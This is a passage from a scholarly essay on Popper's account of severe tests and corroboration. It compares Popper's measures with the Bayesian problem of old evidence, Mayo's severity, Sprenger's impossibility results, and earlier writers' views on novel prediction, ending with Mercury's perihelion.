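| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column, p(e, hb) / p(e, b), comes from Bayes's theorem. Popper also offered it as a simpler measure of severity, and it ranks tests in the same order. Popper and the inductivists therefore agree about which results count most. They disagree about what the scores mean, because Popper held that a universal law has a probability of zero, which stays zero even when multiplied by 100.

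In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), which he wrote mostly in the 1950s, Popper gave the example of a soothsayer who tells a young lady that she will soon meet an interesting young gentleman. This is so likely anyway that it doesn't support the soothsayer's theories when it comes true. The prediction that led to the discovery of Neptune was much less likely to come true by chance. If an unknown planet was equally likely to be anywhere around the zodiac, the chance that it lay within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted place was 2 in 360, which gives a severity of about 0.99.

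The score depends on how one describes the result. The English astronomer James Challis, who had Adams's figures, saw Neptune before the Berlin observers did, but he did not notice that it moved. His result, described as a faint unrecorded star near the predicted place, was quite likely whether or not Newton's theory was right.

Precise predictions also make for severer tests. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, compared two reports about a coin that is supposed to be fair. One says that the proportion of heads in 100 tosses was within 13.5 percentage points of a half, and the other that the proportion in a million tosses was within 0.135 points of a half. A fair coin would produce either result about 99.3% of the time. Popper assumed that without the hypothesis every proportion of heads is equally likely, so the probabilities of the two reports are 0.27 and 0.0027. The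 severities are then about 0.57 and 0.99. (Popper printed 0.76 for the smaller sample, apparently because he forgot to double the margin.)

For most theories nobody can calculate such figures. Popper thought that logic alone could not supply them and that the ranking of tests mattered more than the numbers. But even the ranking depends on what the background knowledge b contains. Popper required b to be consistent with the theory under test, so anyone testing Einstein's theory of gravitation has to remove Newton's from b. The eclipse result is then improbable only because it is a precise figure, not because it conflicts with what physicists had good reason to expect. Yet Popper went on to describe Einstein's prediction as improbable "in the light of earlier theories". He said that it may not always be easy to decide what to exclude from b, but he did not pursue the problem further.

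### Known facts and repeated tests

The bottom row of the table expresses the exclusive thesis numerically. If e is already part of b, its probability is 1 with or without the theory, so the severity is (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0. Popper himself stated that a result that follows from the background knowledge neither corroborates nor undermines any theory. By this measure, Newton's explanation of the precession of the equinoxes, which Whewell counted among the best evidence for universal gravitation, would not corroborate the theory, because astronomers had known about precession since antiquity.

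Popper used the same idea to explain why repeating a test becomes less and less worthwhile. He argued that once a theory has passed many tests of one kind, their results become part of the background knowledge, which then gives us no reason to expect the theory to fail another. The next test of that kind is therefore hardly severe.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper worked out the case of a law that says every trial will succeed. The law's score after n successes is n / (n + 2). One success gives 0.33 and two give 0.5, so the second adds 0.17. The tenth adds only about 0.015.

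To get this formula, Popper assumed that before the trials every possible proportion of successes was equally likely. The same assumption implies that after n successes the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 10/11 after nine. This is Laplace's rule of succession, an inductive rule. Popper noticed the resemblance and thought that Laplace had applied his assumptions to the wrong cases. But repeated tests lose their severity only if earlier successes lead us to expect another, and Popper said nobody could justify that expectation.

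Popper could reply that we add to b a general conjecture, such as "trials of this kind succeed", which investigators accept for the time being and may later criticise. But if b instead contained the conjecture that such trials will fail from tomorrow, repeating the trial tomorrow would be a very severe test. Popper has to explain why we should prefer the ordinary conjecture, which is the same difficulty Salmon raised about the helium balloons.

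### The problem of old evidence

Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief by probabilities, face a similar zero, and most of them regard it as a defect to repair. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists who are certain of a fact E give it a probability of 1. For any theory T,

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T) / 1 = P(T).

Physicists count known facts, such as Mercury's orbit, as evidence. But if a known fact has a probability of 1, it leaves a theory exactly as probable as it was, so nothing already known could confirm a theory. Allowing that nobody is completely certain of anything does not help much, because a fact with a probability of 0.999 can multiply a theory's probability by at most about 1.001.

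Colin Howson proposed that we remove the known fact E from the scientists' beliefs and ask how probable E would then have been. If that probability is 0.1 and the theory implies E, then E multiplies the theory's probability by ten. In Popper's terms, we take e out of b before calculating the score. Precession can then support Newton's theory, no matter when anyone discovered the precession.

The problem is that we can remove a fact from background knowledge in more than one way. If we imagine astronomers who don't know about precession, we have to decide whether they still have the old star catalogues from which they could work it out, because that affects how surprising precession would be to them.

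Pregel (2023) argues that we need to explain how people who already knew the fact became more confident in the theory when they gained some new insight, such as seeing that the theory accounts for the fact. Removing the fact does not explain this, Pregel objects, because it means imagining people who did not know it. Daniel Garber had earlier suggested that the new evidence is the discovery that the theory implies the fact. Howson rejected solutions of this kind and held that classical Bayesian theory offers a straightforward one.

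By then he had given up defending the subjective version of that theory, which treats probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, reports the change with some surprise and quotes his verdict that the old-evidence problem is "deceptively simple but actually intractable" for that version.

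Popper did not always put every known fact into b. In a footnote comparing Einstein's theory with Newton's, he took all the evidence available today as e and only a selection from the previous year's evidence as b. Facts that everyone now knows can then give a theory a high score. So the exclusive thesis follows from the formula only if we also decide that b must contain every fact known when the theory was proposed. Someone who accepts Howson's repair can use the same formula without that decision.

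### Sincere attempts to refute

A high score is not enough for corroboration, because Popper also required the evidence e to report the results of sincere efforts to overthrow the hypothesis h. He said that this requirement "cannot be formalized", and that inductivists have a similar problem, because they require people to use all their evidence and no formula can ensure that they do. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he compared a genuine test to an unfair examination, set to make the candidate fail.

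Popper needed a condition like this because, as he observed, nothing is easier than selecting statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis. Each of the eleven results in Sewell's study that agreed with Freudian expectations would have scored highly on its own, because chance would seldom have produced that particular result.

But whether a test is a sincere attempt to refute a theory depends on the investigator's intentions. Suppose two astronomers take identical photographs with identical telescopes, one hoping to refute a theory and the other hoping to vindicate it. If we read Popper's condition literally, only the first astronomer's photograph can corroborate the theory. Critics of predictivism object to this dependence on biography, and it is odd to find it in Popper, who wanted an objective account of science.

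People who want a theory to succeed tend to choose easy tests and forget the failures, which is a reason to require sincerity. But we can detect both faults without knowing anyone's motives, by checking how probable the result was beforehand and whether the record of tests is complete. If the second astronomer's test was just as demanding and the record is just as full, it is hard to see how hoping for success weakens the evidence. Sincerity seems to matter as a sign that someone tested the theory properly.

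### Corroboration and bold theories

Popper also wanted a measure of corroboration, and he argued further that it can't be the theory's probability. Suppose someone rolls a die and we learn that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of some other number falls from 5/6 to 2/3. This supports "six" and counts against "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. Popper concluded that anyone who measures support by probability contradicts himself. The argument is sound against philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap, who used one word, "confirmation", for both a theory's probability and a rise in it. It does not affect Bayesians who measure support by the rise alone.

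Popper's measure of corroboration is the severity formula with one extra term:

C = (p(e, hb) − p(e, b)) / (p(e, hb) + p(e, b) − p(eh, b)).

Here p(eh, b) is the probability that the theory and the result are both true. The extra term limits each theory's score to at most 1 − p(h, b), which fits Popper's preference for bold theories. A bold theory with a prior probability of 0.1 can score up to 0.9, while a cautious one with a prior of 0.4 can score only up to 0.6. A tautology always scores zero because it is certain from the start.

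The philosopher Jan Sprenger (2015) points out in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* that when two theories have passed the same test, the bolder one scores lower on Popper's measure. If we hold p(e, hb) and p(e, b) fixed, the score rises with the theory's prior probability. Suppose that a bold theory and a cautious one both imply a result that had a probability of 0.5. The bold theory, with a prior of 0.1, scores 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.36, and the cautious one, with a prior of 0.4, scores 0.5 / 1.1, or 0.45.

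Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light follows from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism, which has much more content and is therefore less probable. An experiment on light alone tests all of Fresnel's theory but only part of Maxwell's. Popper thought that Fresnel's theory should score higher until someone tested the rest of Maxwell's, as Heinrich Hertz did with his experiments on electric waves, and he designed his measure to give this result. On this view, a bold theory gains a higher score by passing further tests that a cautious theory doesn't have to face. This is reasonable for Fresnel and Maxwell, but it means giving up the idea that a bold theory gets extra credit for any one success.

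The difference also disappears for universal laws, the theories Popper cared about most. If they all have a prior probability of zero, the extra term is zero too, and corroboration equals severity. Two laws that imply the same result then get equal scores, so again the bolder one gains nothing.

Sprenger proved that the conflict does not depend on Popper's particular formula. He considered every measure calculated from the theory's prior probability, the probability of the result, and the probability of the result given the theory. He showed that none of them can reward boldness and also satisfy some modest conditions that Popper's own requirements support.

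One condition concerns two incompatible theories, A and B, that predict a result equally well. The result should corroborate A more if it would have been less likely had A been false than had B been false. Suppose that A has a prior of 0.4 and B a prior of 0.1, and that no other theory allows the result. If A is false, only B could produce the result, and its chance is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. If B is false, the chance is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. The result therefore corroborates A more, and A was already the more probable theory. Sprenger proved that the more probable theory always does better when two such theories raise the probability of the result equally, so anyone who accepts the condition must give the bolder theory less corroboration in these cases.

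His other proof uses two conditions about irrelevant additions. The first is that irrelevant data should not change a hypothesis's score. If a psychologist testing whether high-pitched voices are easier to recognise also records the days on which volunteers came in, those records should make no difference. The second is that adding an irrelevant claim to a theory should not raise its score. A physicist should not be able to raise the score of the wave theory of light by adding the claim that the chicken came before the egg. Sprenger showed that the first condition lets us convert any case into one in which the theory implies the result. In such a case, we can make a theory bolder by adding an irrelevant claim, but under the second condition this cannot raise the score. So a bolder theory can never score higher for the same success.

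Sprenger suspected that the mistake was to compare a theory with all its rivals lumped together, and he did not conclude that scientists should stop trying to measure corroboration. Suppose we test whether a coin is fair and get 53 heads in 100 tosses. On the usual measures, how well the hypothesis of fairness does depends partly on how coins that almost always land heads would have behaved, because those coins affect p(e, b). It should not depend on them. Sprenger suggested comparing a hypothesis with its best-performing rival instead, and left the details to later work.

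### Mayo's severe tests

Deborah Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) defines severity differently from Popper. On her definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a result that fit less well if the hypothesis were false. Popper sometimes came close to this, as when he wrote that a test is more severe the more likely a theory is to fail it. But he calculated the probability of failure from background knowledge, whereas Mayo asks what would happen if the hypothesis were false.

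The difference is clearest when people already believe the hypothesis. Suppose doctors are 95% sure a patient has an infection, and a laboratory test always detects the infection but also gives a positive result for 1 in 100 uninfected patients. The probability of a positive result was about 0.95 beforehand, so the test's severity on Popper's formula is about 0.03. For Mayo the test is very severe, because an uninfected patient would have had a 99% chance of a negative result.

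Known facts can also provide severe tests in Mayo's sense. Marsha read her tape measure before she formed any hypothesis about the width of her desk. If her reading is already in the background knowledge b, Popper's formula gives no credit to her hypothesis that the desk is about 150 centimetres wide for agreeing with it. But the tape measure would almost certainly have given a different reading if the hypothesis were false, so the hypothesis has passed a severe test.

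Some striking results count for less on Mayo's definition. The hormone researchers searched 20 factors and reported only the difference in memory. If luck would produce a difference that large 5% of the time, and we had no other reason to expect one, Popper's formula gives a severity of about 0.90. But if the treatment did nothing, the search had only a 36% chance of finding no difference that unlikely. Popper could dismiss the result as the product of an insincere test, while Mayo can dismiss it because of the procedure, even if the researchers were sincere.

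Her definition also gives a more useful answer about the coin that landed heads 53 times in 100. If the chance of heads were 0.65, we would get more than 53 heads about 99% of the time, so the claim that the chance is below 0.65 has passed a severe test. If the chance were 0.55, we would get more than 53 heads only about 62% of the time, so the claim that it is below 0.55 has not. We can therefore say which biases the experiment has ruled out without giving a single score to the claim that the coin is fair.

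Critics object that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be improbable if few candidate hypotheses are true. Mayo replies, much as Peirce would have, that she is rating procedures, not assigning probabilities to hypotheses. But a patient who tests positive for a rare disease, for example, will usually also want to know how likely they are to have it.

Popper had noticed a different difficulty with large theories. He considered requiring that the result should not be expected if h is false, but decided that this was too strict. Neptune's position follows from both Newton's theory and Einstein's, which contradict each other. If Newton's theory is false because Einstein's is true, the Berlin astronomers would still have found the planet. On Mayo's definition, then, the discovery severely tested the claim that a planet was disturbing Uranus in roughly the way Newton's law describes,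 but not the claim that the law is exact. In 1846 nobody could have explained why the second claim had not been severely tested, because nobody had yet thought of Einstein's theory.

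## Popper's demand for new effects, and how it departs from the earlier writers

Popper's formulas score one theory on one body of evidence, but in chapter 10 of *Conjectures and Refutations* he asked more broadly what a new theory must do before scientists should regard it as an advance on the old one. He described scientists whose existing theories explain some of the facts, leave others unexplained and contradict a few. Popper held that finding one theory that accounts for all these facts, and perhaps also unites two separate theories, is a great achievement but still not enough.

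### Three requirements

He wanted a good new theory to meet three further requirements:

1. It starts from a simple, new and powerful idea that connects things nobody had connected before, as Newton's idea of gravitational attraction connected planets and apples.
2. We can test it independently. Besides explaining the facts its author designed it to explain, it has new consequences that we can check, preferably about phenomena of a new kind.
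3. It passes some new and severe tests.

Popper admitted that the demand for a unifying idea is vague. He pointed out that we can't make it exact by counting a theory's assumptions, because anyone can combine them into one long statement or split them into as many as they like. This is a problem for Leibniz, who thought a hypothesis was more probable the more it explained and the fewer assumptions it needed.

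The demand for independent tests is meant to exclude ad hoc hypotheses, which people introduce to get round a particular difficulty and which have no other testable consequences. The amended hypothesis about nourishing bread is an example, since it predicts nothing new. A theory with new consequences is worth testing even if it fails, because the test will produce a result that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

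We can tell whether a theory has a unifying idea and new consequences by studying it, but we need experiments to tell whether it succeeds. Popper did not think less of theorists whose theories failed those experiments. His example was a theory of how atoms absorb and emit light that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924. In their theory, energy and momentum stay constant only on average over many atomic events, not in each one. If they stay constant in every collision, then when an X-ray bounces off an electron, the scattered X-ray and the recoiling electron should appear at the same moment. On the new theory they would do so only by chance. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger used one counter for the electrons and another for the X-rays, and in 1925 they reported that the two counters went off together far more often than chance allowed.

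The theory had lasted about a year, but Popper ranked it almost as high an intellectual achievement as Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom. He wrote that even the greatest physicist can only guess at nature's secrets and isn't at fault for guessing wrongly. Newton's theory failed in the end too, and Popper thought it a historical accident whether a theory fails after six months or six hundred years.

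### Why it is not enough to take risks

Popper thought a theory could be admirable even if it failed at once, but he also demanded success. To explain why, he asked his readers to imagine scientists who produce one theory after another. Each theory explains everything known so far, including the experiments that refuted the theory before it, and yields a new prediction that fails as soon as someone tests it. These scientists take all the risks that Popper recommended, but he thought they would rightly feel that they were getting no nearer to the truth.

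He argued that anyone can trivially make an ad hoc theory independently testable by attaching some fantastic prediction that nobody has tested yet. Suppose the defender of the amended bread hypothesis adds that an unknown planet lies within a degree of a point he has picked at random on the zodiac. The combined hypothesis now has a precise and risky consequence, but the part about bread is as ad hoc as before. When astronomers find no planet there, he can replace that prediction with another. If risky predictions were enough to make a theory good, each of these combined hypotheses would be a good theory.

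Popper cited the Polish philosopher Jerzy Giedymin, who held that the rules of science must allow nature to defeat scientists at least sometimes. If a theorist could produce good theories without any prediction coming true, test results would make no difference to which theories were good.

The philosopher Kiichi Tachibana disagrees. In *Falsificationism versus Corroborationism*, he argues that nobody can call a prediction fantastic before testing it, and that checking a prediction we already know will fail is not a real test. He adds that experiments refuted the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, so scientists can fail without any rule demanding success. But we can see what is wrong with predicting a planet at random before anyone looks for it. The prediction that led to Neptune was equally improbable without Newton's theory, but Adams and Le Verrier derived the planet's position from that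 theory, while the random planet has nothing to do with the theory about bread.

The same example also raises a problem for Popper, because requiring success does not fully remove the trick. Suppose the chance of finding a planet at the random point is 1 in 100. If astronomers find one, the combined hypothesis has passed a test with a severity of 0.98 on Popper's formula. If a hundred people attach a hundred such predictions to their own theories, about one should succeed. To exclude a lucky success like this one, we have to notice that no single idea connects the planet with the bread. Popper therefore depends heavily on his demand for a unifying idea, the requirement he found hardest to state clearly.

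Popper also argued that we need successes to learn from failures. A prediction usually depends on many assumptions, and when it fails, we have to decide which of them to blame. He wrote that after an unbroken series of refutations we would be "bewildered and helpless", with no clue about where the fault lay. The discovery of Neptune fits his argument. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Newton's theory had succeeded so often that Adams and Le Verrier suspected an unseen planet instead of a mistake in the law of gravitation.

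But they were right to suspect the planet first only if the past successes of Newton's theory were a reason to trust it in a new case, and Popper denied that past success gives any such reason.

### Truth and nearness to the truth

Popper expected readers to object that he was only giving scientists good psychological advice. He accepted that he needed to give logical reasons for demanding success, and gave three.

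One of Popper's reasons for demanding new effects is that successful predictions are a necessary condition of truth, though not a sufficient one. If a theory is true and we can test it independently, all its predictions will succeed, so anyone who wants true theories must want successful predictions. This is correct, but it gives no special weight to new facts, because a true theory must agree with known facts too.

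Popper also appealed to nearness to the truth, which he called "verisimilitude". Scientists often propose a new theory before anyone has refuted the old one, as Copernicus did with Ptolemy's astronomy and Newton did when he wanted to explain the laws of Galileo and Kepler. In such cases, Popper held, we have no reason to think the new theory is nearer to the truth until it has yielded successful predictions that the old theory could not provide. Newton's theory implied that the planets pull one another slightly away from the orbits that Kepler's laws describe. Astronomers found that they do, so Newton's theory had true consequences where Kepler's had false ones.

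This is a better reason for wanting new predictions, because facts that two theories explain equally well can't help us choose between them. Leibniz made much the same point when he compared two people who each claim to have found the key to a coded letter. But a successful prediction may not rule out every rival. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the moon's, and Galileo observed them in 1610. The phases counted against Ptolemy's system, but they agreed as well with Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, as with Copernicus's.

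Popper tried to define nearness to the truth exactly. He called the class of a theory's true consequences its "truth-content" and the class of its false consequences its "falsity-content". One theory is nearer to the truth than another if it has more truth-content without more falsity-content, or less falsity-content without less truth-content. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller separately proved that on this definition no false theory is nearer to the truth than another false theory.

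Kepler's false estimate that the sun rotates in about three days shows why. If we add the truth that the sun has spots, the theory gains a true consequence, that the sun has spots, but also a false one, that the sun has spots and rotates in three days. Removing a falsehood doesn't help either. If someone claims that the sun rotates in three days and is smaller than the earth, and then drops the claim about size, the theory loses a false consequence, but it also loses a true one, that either the sun does not rotate in three days or it is smaller than the earth.

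This was a serious failure, because Popper wanted to say that Newton's theory is nearer to the truth than Kepler's although both are false. His former student Joseph Agassi reported in *Mind* that Popper accepted the refutation but still held the idea in general terms. Agassi (1981) also remarked that Popper had developed the idea to make up for a deficiency in his theory of corroboration.

A better definition would not remove every difficulty. Healy, in *On Popper on Truth*, objects that we can't measure a theory's progress towards the truth unless we already know what is true. Further testing may show that a theory that looks better today has many more false consequences than its rival. Popper recognised that we can only guess which theory is nearer to the truth, but he thought that if a theory passed a test its rival failed, this "may be a good indication" that it was nearer. Most readers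 will see this as an inductive inference from the consequences that have been checked to those that haven't.

Popper's remaining reason for demanding new effects is that the tests of our explanations stay independent only if we keep finding new results. Once people accept a discovery, it becomes background knowledge and stops being a puzzle, so a theory that explains it no longer solves a problem. Hartley's nervous fluid illustrates the danger of lacking independent tests, since his only evidence for it was the phenomena he used it to explain.

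### The reply to Keynes

Popper admitted that the demand for successful new predictions sounds strange. The logical relation between a theory and the evidence does not seem to depend on which came first. Nor does a theory that will fail anyway seem more valuable for having succeeded first. Keynes had concluded that the special value of prediction was imaginary, and Popper agreed that this would follow if a theory's value lay only in its relation to the evidence.

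He replied that the value lies elsewhere. Science is rational, he argued, because of the way scientists choose between theories as knowledge grows. They always choose in a particular situation, with certain theories available and certain problems unsolved. The growth of knowledge and the situation are both partly historical ideas, so prediction, which is also partly historical, may matter too. He added that Keynes had overlooked the fact that "it is through our theories that we learn to observe". Theories prompt the questions that lead people to observe, and the answers to the most important of these questions decide between rival theories. Elsewhere in the book he gave the example of wireless waves, which Hertz produced after Maxwell's theory had implied that they were possible.

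Popper wrote that the evidence a theory predicts may concern past facts, provided nobody knew of that evidence when the theory was first proposed. A historian can therefore predict what is in an unopened archive.

His reply explains why dates matter to some questions. A theory that leads people to discover wireless waves contributes something to science that a later theory of waves already known does not. But Keynes was asking how strongly a body of evidence supports a theory once we have both, and on this question he seems to be right. One of Popper's own examples supports Keynes. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by supposing that moving bodies shrink by just enough to hide the motion. Einstein's special theory of relativity explained it too, and also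 implied that mass and energy are equivalent. Popper preferred Einstein's theory because it led to new crucial experiments, while the rival explanation could only account for a known result. But we can see that Einstein's theory has more consequences, and that they agree with experiment, without knowing when anyone did the experiments.

Popper could say that Keynes's question has no answer, because he thought evidence never supports a theory in the sense Keynes meant. He would then need another justification for preferring theories that have succeeded. The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argued in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* (1972) that Popper never gave one. Maxwell listed several aims that Popper might have had for science, including finding theories that successfully predict unknown phenomena before scientists refute them. He found no reason in Popper's work to think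 that Popper's rules give us a better hope of achieving the aims of science than any other rules would. Popper himself said that success takes luck and a world whose structure is not too intricate for us, but he did not say why a theory's past success should improve our luck.

### Agassi's objection

Popper credited Agassi with showing him that he had never clearly distinguished the demand that a theory be open to new tests from the demand that it pass some of them. Agassi accepted the first demand but rejected the second as a remnant of verificationism, the view that science advances by showing its theories to be true or probable.

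Tachibana quotes a thought experiment by Agassi, who imagines a universe with scientists much like ours, except that every test they carry out refutes a theory. Agassi asked whether these people have proper science, and thought Popper would have to say yes, because they propose bold theories, test them severely and learn from their mistakes. In his chapter, Popper was more hesitant, and thought that the rational side of science, in which people propose and criticise theories, might continue for a time in such a world. But he also held that science would stagnate and lose its empirical character, and that we might decide the structure of the world was beyond our understanding.

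Tachibana takes Agassi's side and argues that such scientists would still make progress. Suppose theory A fails a test that reveals an unexpected fact. Someone then proposes theory B, which explains this fact and everything A got right. B's new prediction also fails, and the test reveals another fact. Someone then proposes theory C, which explains this fact too. Each theory explains more truths than the one before, though no new prediction has succeeded.

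Imre Lakatos, who adopted and modified Popper's requirement, answered this argument by changing the story slightly. In his version, someone thinks of theory C immediately after A fails, before anybody tests B, so C correctly predicts the fact that B's failure reveals. The same theory, with the same consequences, counts as progress in this version but not in Agassi's. Lakatos accepted this conclusion because he thought that science ought to grow fast, and that it degenerates when scientists' imagination doesn't run ahead of the discovery of facts.

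This is a sensible way to judge a group of scientists, since people who keep explaining surprises afterwards and never predict one may well be on the wrong track. But it is a strange way to judge theory C, because the two stories differ only in how quickly someone thought of it, and a theory that took longer to think of can still be true.

In *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom*, Agassi (1999) treated a new fact as one that goes against an expectation, so that a surprise refutes something we believed. On this view, the eclipse measurements were important because they went against Newton's theory, and we don't need to add that they verified a prediction of Einstein's. That fits Popper's emphasis on tests that decide between rival theories, since one theory's success in such a test is the other's failure. But Agassi's view doesn't explain why physicists went on to use Einstein's theory. If they had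 learned only that Newton's theory was wrong, they could have taken up any theory that contradicted it.

Popper answered Agassi in a footnote, admitting that "there may be a whiff of verification here". He thought we have to put up with it if we want to avoid a whiff of instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools. If theories were only tools for exploring the world, a theory that prompted an interesting experiment and failed would have done all we could ask of it. Popper wanted theories to be serious guesses about how the world is, and he thought Bohr, Kramers and Slater had wanted this too.

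Popper had said less about success in his earlier work. According to Tachibana, on the view in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, science could grow by conjectures and refutations alone. By the 1960s Popper held that science also needs some attempts at refutation to fail.

### Was it a late idea?

In a reply to Keynes, Popper wrote that the great founders of the hypothetical method used to stress "saving the phenomena", by which he meant explaining what people already knew. The successful prediction of new effects, he wrote, "seems to be a late idea, for obvious reasons". He thought that perhaps some pragmatist had mentioned it first, and that people had hardly ever explicitly distinguished predicting known effects from predicting new ones. He may have been thinking of Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. Earlier in the chapter he had cited Peirce on testing a theory's most unlikely consequences.

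The idea that predicting new phenomena counts in a hypothesis's favour was at least two centuries older than pragmatism. Boyle, Leibniz and Huygens had all praised hypotheses that do this, and Whewell had distinguished predicting more facts of a familiar kind from explaining facts of a different kind.

Popper had even read one of these texts, Leibniz's letter to Conring. He discussed it in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which he wrote mostly before this chapter. He was interested in what Leibniz wrote about probability, and complained that Leibniz had not realised that a simple and powerful hypothesis is logically improbable. He did not mention that Leibniz praised successful prediction in the same letter.

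### Popper compared with his predecessors

Popper was therefore wrong to think that the demand for new effects was recent, but his version differs from the earlier ones. The table lists the main differences.

| | What must be new | Do known facts also count? | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz | Phenomena or experiments that nobody has tried | Yes. A hypothesis is more probable the more it explains from fewer assumptions | We can use the hypothesis in place of the truth |
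| Herschel | Cases outside the work that produced the law, preferably surprising ones. People may already know them | Yes | The law is well founded |
| Whewell | Facts not yet observed or, for consilience, facts of a different kind that the theorist was not thinking of | Yes | The theory contains a large portion of truth. Consilience makes it certain |
| Peirce | Consequences that the investigator names before checking them, preferably ones that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false | Barely. They are a reason to test the hypothesis | The hypothesis gains a standing among scientific results |
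| Popper | Testable consequences that nobody knew when the theory was proposed, preferably of a new kind | The theory must explain them, but gets no corroboration from them | The theory is better than its predecessor and may be nearer to the truth, but is not probable |

Popper's claim is stronger than the others because he held that only the results of genuine tests count in a theory's favour. Leibniz, Herschel and Whewell all thought that a theory also gains credit by explaining known facts well. Peirce came closest to Popper, but he sometimes gave slight weight to a pattern found after the fact.

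Popper also claimed much less for successful predictions than the earlier writers did. The contrast with Whewell is sharpest, because both doubted that such success could be chance. Whewell concluded that the theory must be true. Popper wrote that the success of predictions as bold as those of Neptune and the bending of starlight "could hardly be due to coincidence or chance", but he concluded only that the theory had earned a high degree of corroboration. In the preface to *Conjectures and Refutations* he denied that anyone can establish a theory even as probable. Healy notes that if we don't allow a theory any truth, its predictive success remains something of an unexplained accident. Popper's suggestion that a successful theory may be nearer to the truth would explain the success, but only if success is some reason to believe that suggestion.

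Like Popper, Peirce refused to assign probabilities to theories. But Peirce believed that a good method leads to the truth in the long run, which gave him a reason Popper lacked to rely on the method's results.

It is less clear how strictly Popper meant "only". His rule was that confirmations should count only if they result from risky predictions, and he wrote in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that "only the results of genuine tests can support *h*", where *h* is the theory. In both places he was excluding observations that people make without any risk to the theory. Seeing a white swan doesn't necessarily support the claim that all swans are white, but Popper allowed that it may if we had good reason to think that the bird in the pond was a black swan. A white swan is hardly a new effect, so a genuine test can have an ordinary result as long as we had reason to expect a different one.

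In chapter 10, Popper also listed six kinds of case in which a new theory seems to agree better with the facts than an old one. The new theory may make more precise claims that stand up to more precise tests, explain more facts, or explain them in more detail. It may have passed tests that the old one failed, suggested new tests and passed them, or connected previously unconnected problems. Only one of the six requires tests that nobody had considered before the theory appeared. He also granted that a theorist can sometimes bring a theory nearer to the truth by designing it to explain the results that refuted its predecessor.

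Popper's texts thus support the exclusive thesis as a claim about corroboration, which a theory gains only by surviving genuine tests, but not the broader claim that only predicting new effects makes one theory better than another. He also expected a new theory to explain the known facts, and would have faulted one that did not.

If support is measured by probability, it is usually inconsistent to count a theory's failure to explain known facts against it but give it no credit for explaining them. The exception is a theory that its author adjusted until it agreed with the facts. Popper's refusal to give credit for known facts is therefore most convincing when the theorist used those facts to build the theory, and least convincing when the theorist knew them but did not use them.

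## Which facts are new, and whether facts used to build a theory can support it

Popper gave a theory no credit for facts that people already knew when it appeared. Philosophers who shared his admiration for prediction soon found this too strict, and they proposed other ways to decide which facts are new. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, distinguishes three meanings of the word:

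1. A fact has temporal novelty if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory.
2. A fact has use novelty if the theorist did not use it to build the theory.
3. A fact has theoretical novelty if rival theories do not predict it.

The bending of starlight was new for general relativity under all these definitions, so it can't help us choose between them. A small irregularity in Mercury's orbit is a useful test because it counts as new under only some of them.

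### Mercury's unexplained drift

Mercury moves round the sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of the shift. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that it did not account for all of it, and later astronomers put the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds a century, which takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

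Le Verrier had helped to explain the irregularities of Uranus by an unseen planet, and he proposed that unseen matter closer to the sun was likewise affecting Mercury. For decades astronomers looked for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, but there wasn't one. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravitation. In Newton's law, the force weakens with the square of the distance. Hall pointed out that Mercury's perihelion would drift by the right amount if the exponent were about 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen that figure because it produced the drift.

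In November 1915 Einstein calculated the drift from general relativity. His theory implies that in each orbit the perihelion advances, in radians, by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Physicists had measured every quantity in the formula by other means, so Einstein had no number to adjust.

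| Fact and theory | Unknown when proposed? | Not used to build the theory? | Not predicted by the best rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending of starlight, for Einstein's theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's drift, for Einstein's theory | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Mercury's drift, for Hall's law | No | No | Yes |

### The date of the discovery

If only temporally novel facts can support a theory, Mercury's drift gives no support to general relativity, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. The rule would also exclude Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, because botanists had described it long before Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski explained it by the impacts of molecules. Yet scientists took it as important evidence for Einstein and Smoluchowski's theory.

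The rule needs to specify who must be ignorant of the fact. Most writers mean scientists in general. The philosopher Michael Gardner suggested asking what the theorist knew, because someone who knows a fact may shape a theory to fit it without noticing. This version also excludes Mercury's drift, since Einstein knew about it.

John Worrall has asked why on earth it should matter whether a fact was discovered before or after a theory was proposed. Votsis (2014), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, replies that advocates of temporal novelty do have a reason, because nobody can shape a theory to fit a fact that nobody knows. But he agrees that requiring temporal novelty excludes too much, since it rejects facts that the theorist could have used to shape the theory but did not.

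### What the theorist used

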